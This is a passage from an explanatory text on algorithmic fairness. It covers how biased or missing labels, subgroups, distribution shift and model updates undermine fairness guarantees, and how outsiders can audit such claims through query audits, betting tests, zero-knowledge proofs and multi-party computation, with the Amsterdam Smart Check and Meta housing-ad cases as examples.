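One remedy is to use a metric that ignores the labels. In the example above, the women's impact ratio of 0.76 would have indicated a problem. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) examines a bank whose repayment records are skewed against women, for instance because clerks are less lenient with them about deadlines. Only two of the remedies it considers were effective: leaving sex out of the model's inputs, and adjusting the finished model's decisions to achieve demographic parity. Leaving sex out is unreliable when the model can infer it from other features. Demographic parity is more robust, but if the difference in repayment is real, it means lending to more people who will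 default. The bank can't tell from the repayment records alone whether the difference is real.

A developer can also model the bias explicitly, as *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025) does, and train the system to predict the labels that unbiased records would have contained. Any guarantee then depends partly on a guess about the bias. If the employer assumes that managers overlooked 40% of suitable women, it will correct the number of suitable women from 30 to 50. If it assumes 20%, the corrected number will be 37 or 38.

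The employer could instead pay several assessors to rate a random sample of past applicants without seeing their names or sex. This costs more than the other remedies, but it provides new information instead of relying on an added assumption.

### When nobody saw the outcome

Labels can also be missing for everyone a bank or employer turned away, which researchers call the selective labels problem. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), tests of credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misrepresent their accuracy and fairness for all applicants. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024) warns that fairness guarantees for a selected population may not hold for the model in use, especially if the earlier selection was biased.

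The uncertainty can be large. Suppose 1,000 women apply for loans and the bank lends to 600 of them, of whom 500 repay. A new model would approve 400 of those 500, so it appears to approve 80% of the women who would repay. It would also approve 100 of the 400 women the bank turned away. If those 100 would all have repaid and the other 300 would not, the true figure is 500 out of 600, or 83%. If none of the 100 would have repaid and all of the 300 would, it is 400 out of 800, or 50%. Even if the apparent figure for men is also 80%, the bank has very little evidence about whether the model satisfies equal opportunity.

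*Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) cautiously considers every pattern of missing labels compatible with the data, but as the example shows, the resulting range may be too wide to satisfy any useful limit. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) describes filling the gaps with predicted labels, which gives a single figure but depends on how well the predictor works for people unlike those it learned from. The same paper sets demographic parity aside because it doesn't depend on labels, so missing labels don't affect it.

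The bank could also lend to a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. It would lose some money but learn whether those people repay.

### Groups within groups

A model can pass separate fairness tests for sex and race and still treat Black women badly. Suppose 400 people apply, 100 from each combination of sex and race. The model shortlists 50 Black men, 30 Black women, 30 white men and 50 white women. The selection rate is 40% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants. The impact ratios for sex and race are therefore both 1, yet the model selects Black women at only 60% of the rate of white women.

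Kearns and co-authors call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to secure a particular result. Their remedy, as Grazioso and colleagues explain, is to require parity for every subgroup in a large class, such as every combination of protected characteristics, not just for a few groups chosen in advance.

Groups quickly become small when attributes are combined. Two sexes, seven ethnic categories, two age bands and a yes-or-no record of disability make 56 combinations. If 5,000 people apply, the average combination contains 89 of them. Using Hoeffding's inequality to put an upper bound on all 56 selection rates, at an overall δ of 5%, would add about 20 percentage points to each observed rate. Few models could pass a strict test with margins that wide.

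Kearns and co-authors deal with this by weighting each subgroup's disparity by its size. This makes the problem manageable but gives small groups less protection. A 20-point disparity for a group that makes up 1% of applicants counts as only 0.2 points.

An employer therefore has to decide what to do about a gap that it can't measure precisely. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to correct the model, collect more data, keep monitoring or do nothing for now. The choice depends on the size of the gap, how uncertain it is, how many people are in the group and how serious a mistake would be. In simulations, the rule reduced the average loss from wrong decisions by 19% compared with acting on the size of the gap alone. The option to collect more data is a useful addition to a safety test, which returns only "No Solution Found" when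 no model passes.

### Outcomes with more than two categories

Most fairness metrics also reduce the decision to a yes or no. Real decisions often have more than two outcomes, and merging them can hide a disparity. Suppose an employer invites 40% of men to an interview, puts 10% on a reserve list and rejects the rest. It invites 20% of women and puts 30% on the reserve list. If "not rejected" counts as the favourable outcome, both groups have a rate of 50%.

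Grazioso and colleagues tested how much this matters. They sorted people in the census data into three classes by income and education, trained a model to predict the class and measured the demographic parity gap between the sexes. Across all three classes, the gap was 32 percentage points. When they merged two of the classes after prediction, leaving only low-income, less educated people and everyone else, the gap fell to 5 points. Retraining the model on just those two categories reduced it to 2 points.

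On a data set about students who drop out, stay enrolled or graduate, the gap in precision between groups defined by gender and international status was 63 points with all three outcomes and 23 points for a model trained to predict only whether a student would drop out. Using two outcomes occasionally overstated the gap instead. The gap in accuracy was 40 points for a model trained to separate enrolled students from the rest, compared with 24 points with all three outcomes.

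Part of the understatement arises because the full measure takes the largest disparity, which a single comparison may miss. On the census data, an auditor who tried all three ways of merging the predicted classes and kept the largest demographic parity gap would have recovered the 32-point gap. On the student data, the same approach would have found 41 points instead of 48. An employer who must use a yes-or-no metric should therefore run it on each category in turn and correct δ for the extra tests.

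### When nobody recorded the group

All of these tests require knowing who belongs to which group. Employers and lenders often don't know this, because they never asked, applicants declined to answer, or the law restricts the use of such data.

A common workaround is to estimate race or ethnicity from a person's surname and address. The software looks up how people with that surname describe themselves in the census, combines this with the ethnic make-up of the neighbourhood, and calculates a probability for each category. The analyst then often assigns each person to the most likely category.

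Even random errors can hide a disparity. Suppose a model selects 50% of white applicants and 38% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.76. There are equal numbers in each group, and the software puts 20% of each in the wrong one. The applicants it classes as Black are then 80% Black and 20% white, with a selection rate of

0.8 × 38% + 0.2 × 50% = 40.4%

Among people classified as white, the rate is 47.6%. The measured ratio is 0.85, so a model that fails the four-fifths benchmark appears to pass it.

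In practice, classification errors are not random. The software is more likely to misclassify Black applicants who live in mostly white neighbourhoods, and these applicants may also differ from other Black applicants in income, schooling and chance of selection. If the misclassified Black applicants are mostly successful ones, the measured disparity can be larger than the true one. The employer therefore can't assume that the error is in a safe direction, and the δ of the safety test does not include this error.

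The best fix is to ask applicants to state their group voluntarily and to hide their answers from the people who decide. If only some applicants answer, the employer can use those answers to estimate how often the software is wrong and widen the bound accordingly. This assumes that people who answer resemble those who don't.

### When the applicants change

Distribution shift is a difference between the people in the test data and the people the system is later used on. It can cause a system that met a fairness limit in testing to violate it later, even if the model hasn't changed.

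Suppose an employer has a limit on the impact ratio for race. Its model selects 50% of Black men, 30% of Black women and 45% of white applicants of either sex. Half the applicants in the safety data are women, so the selection rate for Black applicants is 40% and the ratio is 0.89. The employer then advertises somewhere new, where 80% of applicants are women. The rate for Black applicants drops to 34% and the ratio to 0.76.

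*Fairness Guarantees Under Demographic Shift* (Giguere, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) presents Shifty, a version of the Seldonian procedure designed for this situation. Shifty needs no data on the new applicants, but the user must name the characteristic whose proportions will change and give its new proportions, or a range for each. This characteristic can be different from the one the fairness limit protects.

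If the new proportions are known, Shifty gives each record in the safety test a weight:

weight = new share of the person's category ÷ old share of that category

The shares are calculated among the people the metric covers, here Black applicants. Each woman's record is weighted by 0.8 ÷ 0.5 = 1.6 and each man's by 0.2 ÷ 0.5 = 0.4. The weighted selection rate for Black applicants is 34%, the same rate the employer will see later. Shifty computes its confidence bound from the weighted records and rejects the model.

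If the user gives only a range of proportions, Shifty searches that range for the worst bound and returns the model only if that bound passes. In the example, the ratio is exactly 0.8 when 70% of applicants are women. An employer who expects between 50% and 70% would therefore almost always get "No Solution Found" for this model, and would need one whose ratio stays further above 0.8 across that range.

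Giguere and colleagues tested Shifty on the census data, with a fairness limit for race and a shift in the proportions of men and women. They ran 25 trials for each amount of training data and set δ at 5%. Ordinary Seldonian algorithms met the limits before the shift but often broke them afterwards. Shifty's failure rate stayed below 5% after the shift. Its models were as accurate as those from the ordinary Seldonian algorithms, but it needed slightly more data to return a model reliably. Three methods without this kind of safety test, including Fairlearn, broke the disparate impact limit in every trial, before and after the shift.

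When Shifty had only a range of proportions, its models still met the limits, but for some constraints it often returned no model. The experiments give only a rough estimate of the failure rate, since a rate below 5% in 25 trials means at most one failure. The researchers also created the shifts artificially, by resampling, so that Shifty's assumptions were certain to hold.

Those assumptions are the guarantee's main weakness in practice. Shifty requires that only the proportions of people in each category change, while the mix of features, outcomes and protected characteristics within each category stays the same. If the new advertisement attracts more women and they are also less experienced than earlier female applicants, the guarantee no longer applies. Giguere and colleagues acknowledge this, and note that the guarantee can also fail if the user's forecast of the proportions is wrong.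 An employer can check the forecast as new applications arrive. It should also be prepared to rerun the whole safety test on recent applicants, which requires no assumption about how applicants have changed.

### Effects that take years to appear

A decision can look fair when it is made and still do harm later. If a bank equalises approval rates by lending to people who can't afford the repayments, it may leave the disadvantaged group worse off. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* introduces an algorithm called ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness) that applies the fairness constraint to the later effects of decisions.

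In the paper's main example, a bank wants to be sure that a new model will not reduce the savings of applicants from a disadvantaged group. The measure of unfairness is

g(θ) = τ − average savings rate of the group two years later, under model θ

where τ (tau) is the group's average under the old model. ELF then gives the usual high-confidence guarantee for g(θ).

The bank can't wait two years to test each candidate, so ELF, like RobinHood, reweights a log of the old model's decisions and their results. Each record's weight is the probability that the new model would make the same decision, divided by the probability that the old model would. If the old model approved a certain kind of applicant 25% of the time and the new one would do so 75% of the time, each approval of such an applicant gets a weight of 3 and each refusal gets a weight of 1/3. The weighted average estimates the savings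 rate the new model would have produced.

This works only if the old model had some chance of making every decision that the new one might make. A bank that always refused applicants below a fixed score has no record of what happens when it lends to them, which is the selective labels problem again. ELF also assumes that the same decision affects a person in the same way whichever model makes it. That is reasonable if the new model makes a few extra loans, but doubtful if it lends so much in one area that house prices rise.

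The most serious limitation is that the guarantee holds only if the world has not changed since the bank collected its data, which by design are at least two years old. The paper acknowledges that this assumption may become unreasonable as the delay grows. ELF and Shifty therefore solve separate problems, and a bank worried about both later effects and a changing population can't simply rely on either.

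### When the provider changes the model

Many companies now use a general-purpose language model to read job applications. They usually pay a provider such as OpenAI or Google for online access to the model, so they can't retrain it or examine its training data. They can still run the safety test on its answers, as with any bought model, but the result applies only to the version that produced those answers.

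*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) compared several language models with a model built for hiring, and rated the language models as decent at classifying résumés. The language models' biases are less predictable. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, gave 14 language models about 24,000 pairs of applicant profiles for real American job advertisements. The profiles in each pair differed only in the applicant's name, which was distinctively Black in one and distinctively white in the other. The task was to decide whether to invite the applicant to a phone interview.

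The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, chose applicants with white names 2.1 percentage points more often than those with Black names, compared with a gap of 1.6 points among large American employers in an earlier field experiment. Of the 13 newer models, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear preference. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 newer models tested for gender favoured women, in one case by 5.8 points.

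Only one of the models dates from 2023, so the study is weak evidence of a general trend over time. It is much stronger evidence that an employer can reverse the direction of a bias by switching models. The study measured the effect of a name, since the résumés in each pair were otherwise identical. Real applicants' résumés differ, so an employer still has to measure the impact ratio among its own applicants.

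*Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) examined how long such a measurement lasts. The task was choosing start-ups to invest in, not hiring, but the method was similar. Facchini kept the pitch the same and changed the founder's name and university. He tested four models in September 2025 and returned a year later. Providers had retired two of them, and a third was no longer available through the same service.

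The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, had a different pattern of bias under the same name. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, and its preference for French names over white American ones had disappeared. The evidence for the overall change is strong (p = 0.005), but no single difference passed the stricter test that allows for the small number of names. Facchini can't tell whether the provider changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

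Elite university graduates still had an advantage with new model versions, but sometimes in a different form. With the older DeepSeek model, they were 7 percentage points more likely to get funding, and those funded received about €30,000 more than other funded founders. With its successor, they were 33 points more likely to get funding, but those funded received only about €9,000 more. An auditor who looked only at the amounts would have concluded that the advantage had nearly disappeared.

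Providers gave between zero and six months' notice of changes to their models, but an employer in New York City can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. Facchini recommends repeating the audit whenever the model changes and labeling every response with the model version that produced it.

Each update also counts as another attempt, so the employer has to divide δ among the tests it expects to run. With four updates a year, an annual δ of 5% allows 1.25% for each test. The employer can reuse the same safety data if the provider doesn't train on the applications it receives, but not if the employer has been rewording its instructions to the model until a version passes. A company that needs more stability can run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers, where nobody else can change it.

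### Cut-offs and human reviewers

Many models produce a score, and the company sets the cut-off for passing. A fairness limit that holds at one cut-off may fail at another. Suppose the scores of men and women follow bell curves with the same spread, and 50% of men and 45% of women pass, so women pass at 0.9 times the rate of men. If the company then has fewer vacancies and raises the cut-off until only 5% of men pass, about 3.8% of women will pass, and the ratio will fall to 0.77. The safety test has to use the cut-off the company will apply, or cover the whole range it might choose from.

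People who review the model's output can change the disparity too. If the model's ratio is 0.9, and recruiters then accept 80% of the men on the shortlist and 70% of the women, the final ratio is 0.79. Reviewers could also reduce a disparity. A guarantee for the model alone doesn't cover the final decisions, so the employer won't know the reviewers' effect without measuring those decisions.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

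Amsterdam faced most of these problems at once. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to decide which welfare applications to investigate. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports examined the system with *MIT Technology Review* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* sets out the analysis, and Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the people involved.

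Investigators in Amsterdam can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes, and they find nothing wrong in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped its Smart Check model would flag fewer people than its caseworkers did and be right more often. The model used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out sex, nationality and age. It sent every application scoring above 0.56 to an investigator.

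The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations, and both the labels and the population were questionable. Caseworkers had decided which cases were "investigation worthy", a label the city admitted was open to interpretation. More than half of the training cases had this label, but caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people.

The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It tested the first version on applications from 2021 and 2022, and experts re-examined the flagged cases without consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7% of applicants without Dutch nationality and 13.7% of those with it. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely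 than women.

A different metric would have given the opposite result. Among the people the model flagged, it was wrong for 40% of the Dutch and 33% of the non-Dutch.

The city also measured its caseworkers' bias, which few organisations do before they introduce a model. The caseworkers had the opposite bias and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. Among the cases worth investigating, it gave more weight to people with a Western nationality and less to people with a non-Western one, and it did the reverse among the other cases. This almost eliminated the gap between the two groups on the test applications. It did not remove the gap between men and women, and Lighthouse Reports found that it made the model worse for full-time parents, a group whose results the city had not checked. Hans de Zwart, a digital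 rights advocate who had advised the city, warned officials that the model could still discriminate against migrant women even if it treated migrants fairly overall.

The city's Participation Council, which represents welfare recipients, had objected earlier. It persuaded officials to drop some features, including age, and in March 2022 it called for an end to the project, arguing that an algorithm was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

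The city went ahead with a live pilot in the summer of 2023 and ran nearly 1,600 applications through the model. Smart Check flagged more people than before, and it was no better than caseworkers at finding cases that deserved an investigation. The bias had also reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones.

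Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a cut-off that was too low, which is unsurprising for a model trained on data where half the cases were suspicious. The city could have raised the cut-off. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 14% of the men, a 22% higher rate for women would be a difference of 3 percentage points, slightly less than the margin of error.

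Pulitzer Center reports that caseworkers reviewed the same applications as the model during the pilot, but Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced them, so the city could no longer compare the two.

A high-confidence guarantee might have made the city more cautious about the reweighted model, since reweighting comes with no bound on failure. But it would have covered the test applications and the caseworkers' labels, and it could have failed in the pilot for the same reasons.

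The project's staff wanted about another year to refine the model. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, conceded that the city could not say for certain that it was not discriminating. In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He later explained that a pilot with an algorithm that showed enormous bias would have been very hard to justify. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a contract with the consulting firm Deloitte.

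Amsterdam then went back to relying on its caseworkers. It has promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but has postponed it several times.

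## How an outsider can check the claim

Amsterdam ran its own tests of Smart Check and stopped the project when the results were bad. Regulators and rejected applicants can't count on every organisation to do that. Suppose an employer announces that its model passed a safety test for an impact ratio of 0.8, with δ at 5%. An outsider may want to check that the employer calculated the metric correctly, that the model it tested is the one it uses, and that the result still holds for recent applicants.

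With most methods, an outsider can answer only one or two of these questions. For example, an organisation could submit one model for audit and use another, and a correct calculation would not reveal this.

### Auditing by query

Auditors often cannot inspect the model, but they can send it profiles, record its outputs and calculate the metric from those. The effort depends on how many outputs they need.

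Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, simulated such audits. Their models predicted who earns more than $50,000, using either a 2018 survey of Californians or the older census data common in fairness experiments. The largest gap allowed between men and women was 5 percentage points. The auditor checked up to 4,000 people, one at a time, and stopped once the evidence was strong enough to decide whether the model met that limit.

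When the gap in selection rates was 17 points, the auditor needed about 200 answers on average. When it was 9 points, the average was about 2,400, and more than a quarter of the audits ended without a verdict. Equal opportunity was harder to check, because only people who actually earned more than $50,000 counted toward it. On the older data, two models had gaps of 7.5 and 8.2 points, clearly above the limit, but 70% to 80% of the audits reached no verdict.

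Seeing the model's raw scores instead of just its decisions sometimes helped. With the scores, the auditor needed about 700 answers to detect the 9-point gap. But this version of the audit compares the groups' average scores, and a model can give groups similar average scores and still select them at different rates. For equal opportunity, the raw scores gave no consistent advantage.

The stopping rule was meant to keep the risk of wrongly rejecting a model that met the limit at 5%, but Pitsiorlas and colleagues do not claim that it guarantees this. In one case, the auditor rejected such a model in 2 of 20 runs. A verdict from this kind of audit is therefore weaker evidence than a pass in a safety test with an exact bound.

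The choice of metric can matter more than the statistics. One of the models, trained for equal selection rates, had a selection-rate gap of only 0.4 points on the older census data, but its equal-opportunity gap was 32 points. An auditor told to check only selection rates would have approved it.

A query audit can establish how the system responded to a particular set of profiles. The auditor has to trust that the same system evaluates real applicants and that the profiles resemble those applicants. Whoever orders the audit also has to decide what happens if the result is inconclusive. A system that is already running will usually stay in use after an inconclusive audit, whereas an inconclusive safety test keeps a new model out of use.

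### Monitoring without false alarms

If a regulator repeats an ordinary statistical test every month to account for changing applicants and models, false alarms add up, just as wrong approvals do when a developer keeps trying new models. If each test has a 5% false alarm rate, a fair system has about a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year.

Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, describe a test that avoids this problem. The auditor starts with €1 of imaginary money and bets on the system's decisions, taking them in pairs of one man and one woman. Before seeing each pair, the auditor chooses a stake λ, and afterwards multiplies the money by

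1 + λ × (man's result − woman's result)

A result is 1 if the system shortlists the person and 0 if it doesn't. With a stake of 0.24, the auditor's money grows by 24% if the system shortlists only the man, shrinks by 24% if it shortlists only the woman, and otherwise stays the same. A negative stake is a bet that the system favours women. The software adjusts the stake after each pair, based on the results so far.

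If the two selection rates are equal, no stake makes money on average. Ville's inequality then implies that the auditor has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching €20, however long the betting goes on. The auditor can therefore check the total after every pair and raise an alarm at €20, and the risk of a false alarm over the whole period is at most 5%.

In the earlier example, where a model selects 50% of men and 38% of women, the best stake is 0.24. An auditor who used it from the start would reach €20 after a little over 200 pairs on average. A real auditor has to learn the right stake along the way, so would need more pairs.

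This version tests for any difference at all, but most fairness constraints allow some. The auditor can subtract the permitted gap from each result and run two games, one for each direction, with half the money in each. The number of pairs needed grows roughly with

1 / (true gap − permitted gap)²

For a true gap of 12 points, permitting 5 points about triples the number of pairs.

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with standard tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Repeating a standard test without correction sometimes detected unfairness faster, but only with a false alarm rate above 50%. A corrected version, which used a stricter threshold for each new batch, was slower than the betting test. In another experiment, they replaced a fair model with an unfair one after 400 steps. The betting test still detected the unfairness and kept its false alarm rate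 within the limit, while the corrected standard test sometimes exceeded it.

The betting test will eventually detect a gap that opens and never closes, but it may miss a temporary one, such as a gap caused by a biased update that lasts two weeks. The auditor can also use decisions that an organisation collected for another purpose, even if they aren't a random sample, by reweighting them, though this usually makes detection slower.

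The 5% limits the risk of accusing a fair model, whereas the δ of a safety test limits the risk of approving an unfair one. A year without an alarm therefore does not prove that the system is fair, especially if few people applied. An employer could use the same mathematics to bet that the gap is within the limit, and reaching €20 would then be evidence of compliance.

If the auditor sees every decision as the employer makes it, the auditor doesn't need to know which model produced it, and the result stays current. The auditor can also include recruiters' final decisions, which a test of the model alone would miss. But the employer must supply a complete and accurate record, including each applicant's group.

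### Proving a property of a secret model

Companies may refuse to show auditors a model because it is a trade secret or because it could reveal personal data it was trained on. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, still let a company prove a statement about secret data without disclosing it.

The company first calculates a string of characters from its model, called a commitment. The commitment doesn't reveal the model, but the company can't later swap in a different model that matches it. The company then produces a proof that the committed model has a certain property. Someone who checks the proof learns that the model has the property and almost nothing else. If the model lacks the property, the company has practically no chance of passing the check.

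*FairProof* (Yadav, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) used this to give individual customers a certificate of individual fairness, the idea that similar people should get the same result. For each possible value of the protected characteristic, the software works out how much the customer's other details could change before the model's decision might change. The certificate states the smallest of these amounts. If it is large, the customer would have got the same result with a different sex, for example, even if their other details had also differed slightly.

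FairProof took about 1.2 minutes per person on a data set of German loan applicants, and the certificate was only 43.5 kilobytes. But the networks were tiny, with at most ten units in their hidden layers, and Yadav and colleagues did not implement the commitment step, leaving it to existing techniques.

A certificate of this kind is little help in checking an impact ratio. A model that ignores sex but rejects everyone who has had a career break could receive an excellent certificate for every woman and still shortlist far fewer women than men.

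OATH, a system that Franzese, Shamsabadi and Haddadi (2024), in *OATH*, designed, checks group metrics such as selection rates. It has three phases:

1. The company commits to a model and a data set, and proves that the model's fairness gap on that data is within the limit. This took 157 seconds for 45,222 people.
2. The company uses the model to answer real customers. Each customer's software sends the auditor a kind of digital fingerprint of the question and the answer, which reveals neither. This phase took about a quarter of a second per customer.
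3. The company proves that the gap among those real customers is also within the limit. The auditor picks a random sample of answers, and the company proves that the committed model produced them and that nobody altered the records.

The sample makes the final phase affordable. If the company cheats by enough to change the measured gap by ε, and the auditor checks ν answers from each group, the chance of catching the company is at least

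1 − (1 − ε/2)^ν

Franzese and colleagues used 3,800 answers per group. With that sample, a company that understated the gap between groups by one percentage point would have about a 5 in a billion chance of escaping detection, and one that understated it by a quarter of a point would have a 0.9% chance. The required sample does not grow with the number of customers, although the work in some lighter parts of the audit does.

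OATH therefore covers all three of the outsider's questions, at least up to the date of the latest audit. It assumes that customers describe themselves truthfully, nobody creates fake customers, and the company, auditor and customers do not collude. Its method of reducing the gap gives each group its own cut-off score, which can be legally risky.

The final phase took 83 to 85 minutes for a simple logistic regression model. Larger models need far more computation, because the company must produce a separate proof for every checked answer. *FairZK* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) estimates that OATH would need 343,000 seconds, about four days, for a network with 62,000 parameters, the numbers a model learns.

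FairZK calculates a fairness score, rather than proving individual answers, from the model's parameters and summary statistics about the population, such as the average income of men and women. It produced a proof for a model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds on an ordinary laptop.

The score is quick to compute but has limited use. It is an upper limit on the gap in selection rates, but that gap can never exceed 1 (100 percentage points), and the score was above 1 for all 18 models that Zhang and colleagues examined. One neural network had a true gap of 0.7 percentage points and a score of 55. Another, with the same structure and data, had a gap of 9.5 points and a score of 57. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the limits are loose and suggest comparing a model's score with those of similar models. That might help to rank models, but it can't show that a particular model meets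 the four-fifths benchmark.

PANDA, the newest of these systems, is also fast but has a narrower guarantee. It proves that small changes to one particular input do not change the model's prediction. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) reports that PANDA can produce this proof for a network with 2.9 million parameters in five minutes, and that checking it takes ten seconds. Like FairProof's certificates, the proof does not cover selection rates.

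| System | What the company proves | Model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairProof, by Yadav and colleagues | one person's result doesn't depend on a protected characteristic | up to 10 hidden units | about 1.2 minutes per person |
| OATH, by Franzese and colleagues | the fairness gap among real customers is within the limit | logistic regression | 83 to 85 minutes, with 7,600 checked answers |
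| FairZK, by Zhang and colleagues | the value of a fairness score | 47 million parameters | 343 seconds |
| PANDA, by Zhong and colleagues | small changes to one input don't change the result | 2.9 million parameters | 5 minutes |

An audit like OATH is still impractical for the large language models that many employers use to read applications. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters produced a given answer. At that speed, proving 7,600 answers would take 79 days.

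None of these four systems proves a high-confidence guarantee. OATH's proof covers the observed gap, with no margin for chance. In principle a company could add the margin, since Hoeffding's bound is a short calculation from the same counts. It would be harder to prove that the developer chose the model without looking at the safety data, or that nineteen earlier candidates hadn't failed.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes *Confidential-PROFITT*, which lets a company prove that it trained a decision tree under fairness constraints without revealing the tree or the data. With ZkAudit, a company commits to its data and its model and proves that the model was trained on that data. Auditors can then ask for further calculations on both. Franzese and colleagues point out that a proof about training alone is not enough, because a company could choose data on which the constraint is easy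 to meet.

A simpler solution is for the auditor to hold the safety data. The developer would have to commit to each candidate before the auditor tests it, so the auditor would know how many attempts were made and could divide δ accordingly. This requires an auditor with good data on suitable applicants, but very little cryptography.

### Measuring a gap without pooling sensitive data

All of these methods require data on which group each person belongs to. European employers often can't simply ask for it, because data protection law restricts the use of sensitive information such as ethnicity, and applicants may feel unable to refuse. *Co-designing for Compliance* describes a way to monitor hiring systems without giving the employer this information. This approach uses multi-party computation, which lets several organisations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data.

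The design involves an independent third party, such as a research centre or a charity. Once applicants know the result of their application, the third party asks them to volunteer information about themselves. It turns each answer into a number and splits that number into two shares. For example, if the code for a woman is 2 and the random number is 7,413, the shares are

employer's share = 2 + 7,413 = 7,415

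third party's share = −7,413

Each share looks random by itself. The third party sends one to the employer, keeps the other and deletes the original answer. If an applicant declines to answer, the third party creates shares of a dummy value so the employer can't tell who took part.

The employer also knows whom it shortlisted and hired. The two organisations run a joint calculation on the shares and the hiring results that produces only figures for each group, such as selection rates. Neither organisation sees any applicant's group during the calculation. The Boston Women's Workforce Council already uses multi-party computation to compare pay by sex and race without seeing individual employers' data.

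The job platform InfoJobs tried the monitoring design on 1,778,532 applications from the first half of 2024. The whole process took about 46 minutes, fast enough for regular checks. In a separate test with artificial data, the results matched an ordinary calculation almost exactly.

However, InfoJobs acted as the third party itself, and it used only age and gender, which candidates had already chosen to provide. The trial is good evidence that the calculation is practical on a large scale, but it didn't test whether applicants would trust a third party with more sensitive information.

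Low participation could be a serious problem. The 8,429 jobs in the trial received an average of 211 applications each. If a fifth of applicants answered and half of those were women, an average of 21 women per job would have answered. At a selection rate of 40%, the margin of error would be about plus or minus 21 percentage points. An employer would have to combine many jobs to get a useful estimate, and the people who answer may differ from those who don't.

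Multi-party computation protects applicants' privacy better than it protects a regulator from a dishonest employer. The design assumes that both organisations follow the procedure and do not combine their shares, and the third party has to delete the original answers. The calculation would not reveal that an employer had entered false hiring results, but a regulator could check for this by comparing a sample of the entries with the employer's records.

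InfoJobs' main difficulty was interpreting the results. The team could not find a legally appropriate threshold for every kind of job, which made it hard to use the system for automatic alerts. The paper recommends using thresholds to flag risks, not to decide whether discrimination has occurred.

### Meta's Variance Reduction System

The closest real case to an enforced fairness constraint with outside verification is a settlement between the US Justice Department and Meta, and it used none of this cryptography. In June 2022, the department sued Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, over housing advertisements and announced the settlement the same day. The department alleged that Meta's algorithms violated the Fair Housing Act by relying partly on characteristics such as race and sex to decide which users saw the advertisements.

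Meta agreed to pay a civil penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the Act. It also agreed to stop offering advertisers a tool that found people similar to their existing customers, and to build a system that would reduce disparities in who saw housing advertisements. If the department was not satisfied with the new system, the case would go back to court.

An advertiser on Facebook chooses who may see an ad, such as adults living near a certain town. Meta's software then selects which of those people see it, partly by predicting who is likely to respond. The audience can therefore be mostly male or mostly white even if the advertiser never asked for that.

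The Variance Reduction System, which Meta launched for housing advertisements in January 2023, works on this second step. After enough people have seen an advertisement, the system compares the demographic mix of those people with that of everyone eligible to see it. If women have received too few of the views, for example, it changes how the advertisement ranks against others to bring the two mixes closer together. It repeats this throughout the campaign. Meta estimated users' race from surnames and location, a method with the sources of error described earlier, and added random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

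In January 2023 the Justice Department announced targets that Meta had to meet by the end of that year. The difference between the eligible and actual audiences had to be no more than 10% for 91.7% of the covered housing advertisements when measured by sex, and for 81.0% when measured by estimated race and ethnicity. If women made up 50% of the eligible audience and received 42% of the views, the difference would be 8%, which is within the limit.

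An independent reviewer, the consulting firm Guidehouse, was responsible for verifying Meta's compliance. Meta had to give Guidehouse whatever information it needed, and a federal court could settle disputes about what to disclose. Guidehouse could address all three of an outsider's questions by checking Meta's calculations on real advertisements and repeating the check over time. The public still had to rely on the reviewer and on data from Meta.

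Meta's engineers reported a significant improvement in the fairness metric after they introduced the system for all US users (Timmaraju and colleagues, *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). Imana, Shen and colleagues tested the system from outside by buying advertisements (*External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, 2025). They confirmed that it reduced the disparities, but found that it also raised the cost of reaching each person, so an advertiser with a fixed budget reached fewer people.

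Imana and colleagues trace part of the problem to the settlement's metric, which counts views rather than people, so ten views by one woman count as much as one view each by ten women. Meta could also meet the targets by showing an advertisement less often to the group that had been seeing it more, without giving anyone else a better chance of finding a home. The researchers tried an alternative method that reached more people in every group at a lower cost, so fairness did not require the extra expense.

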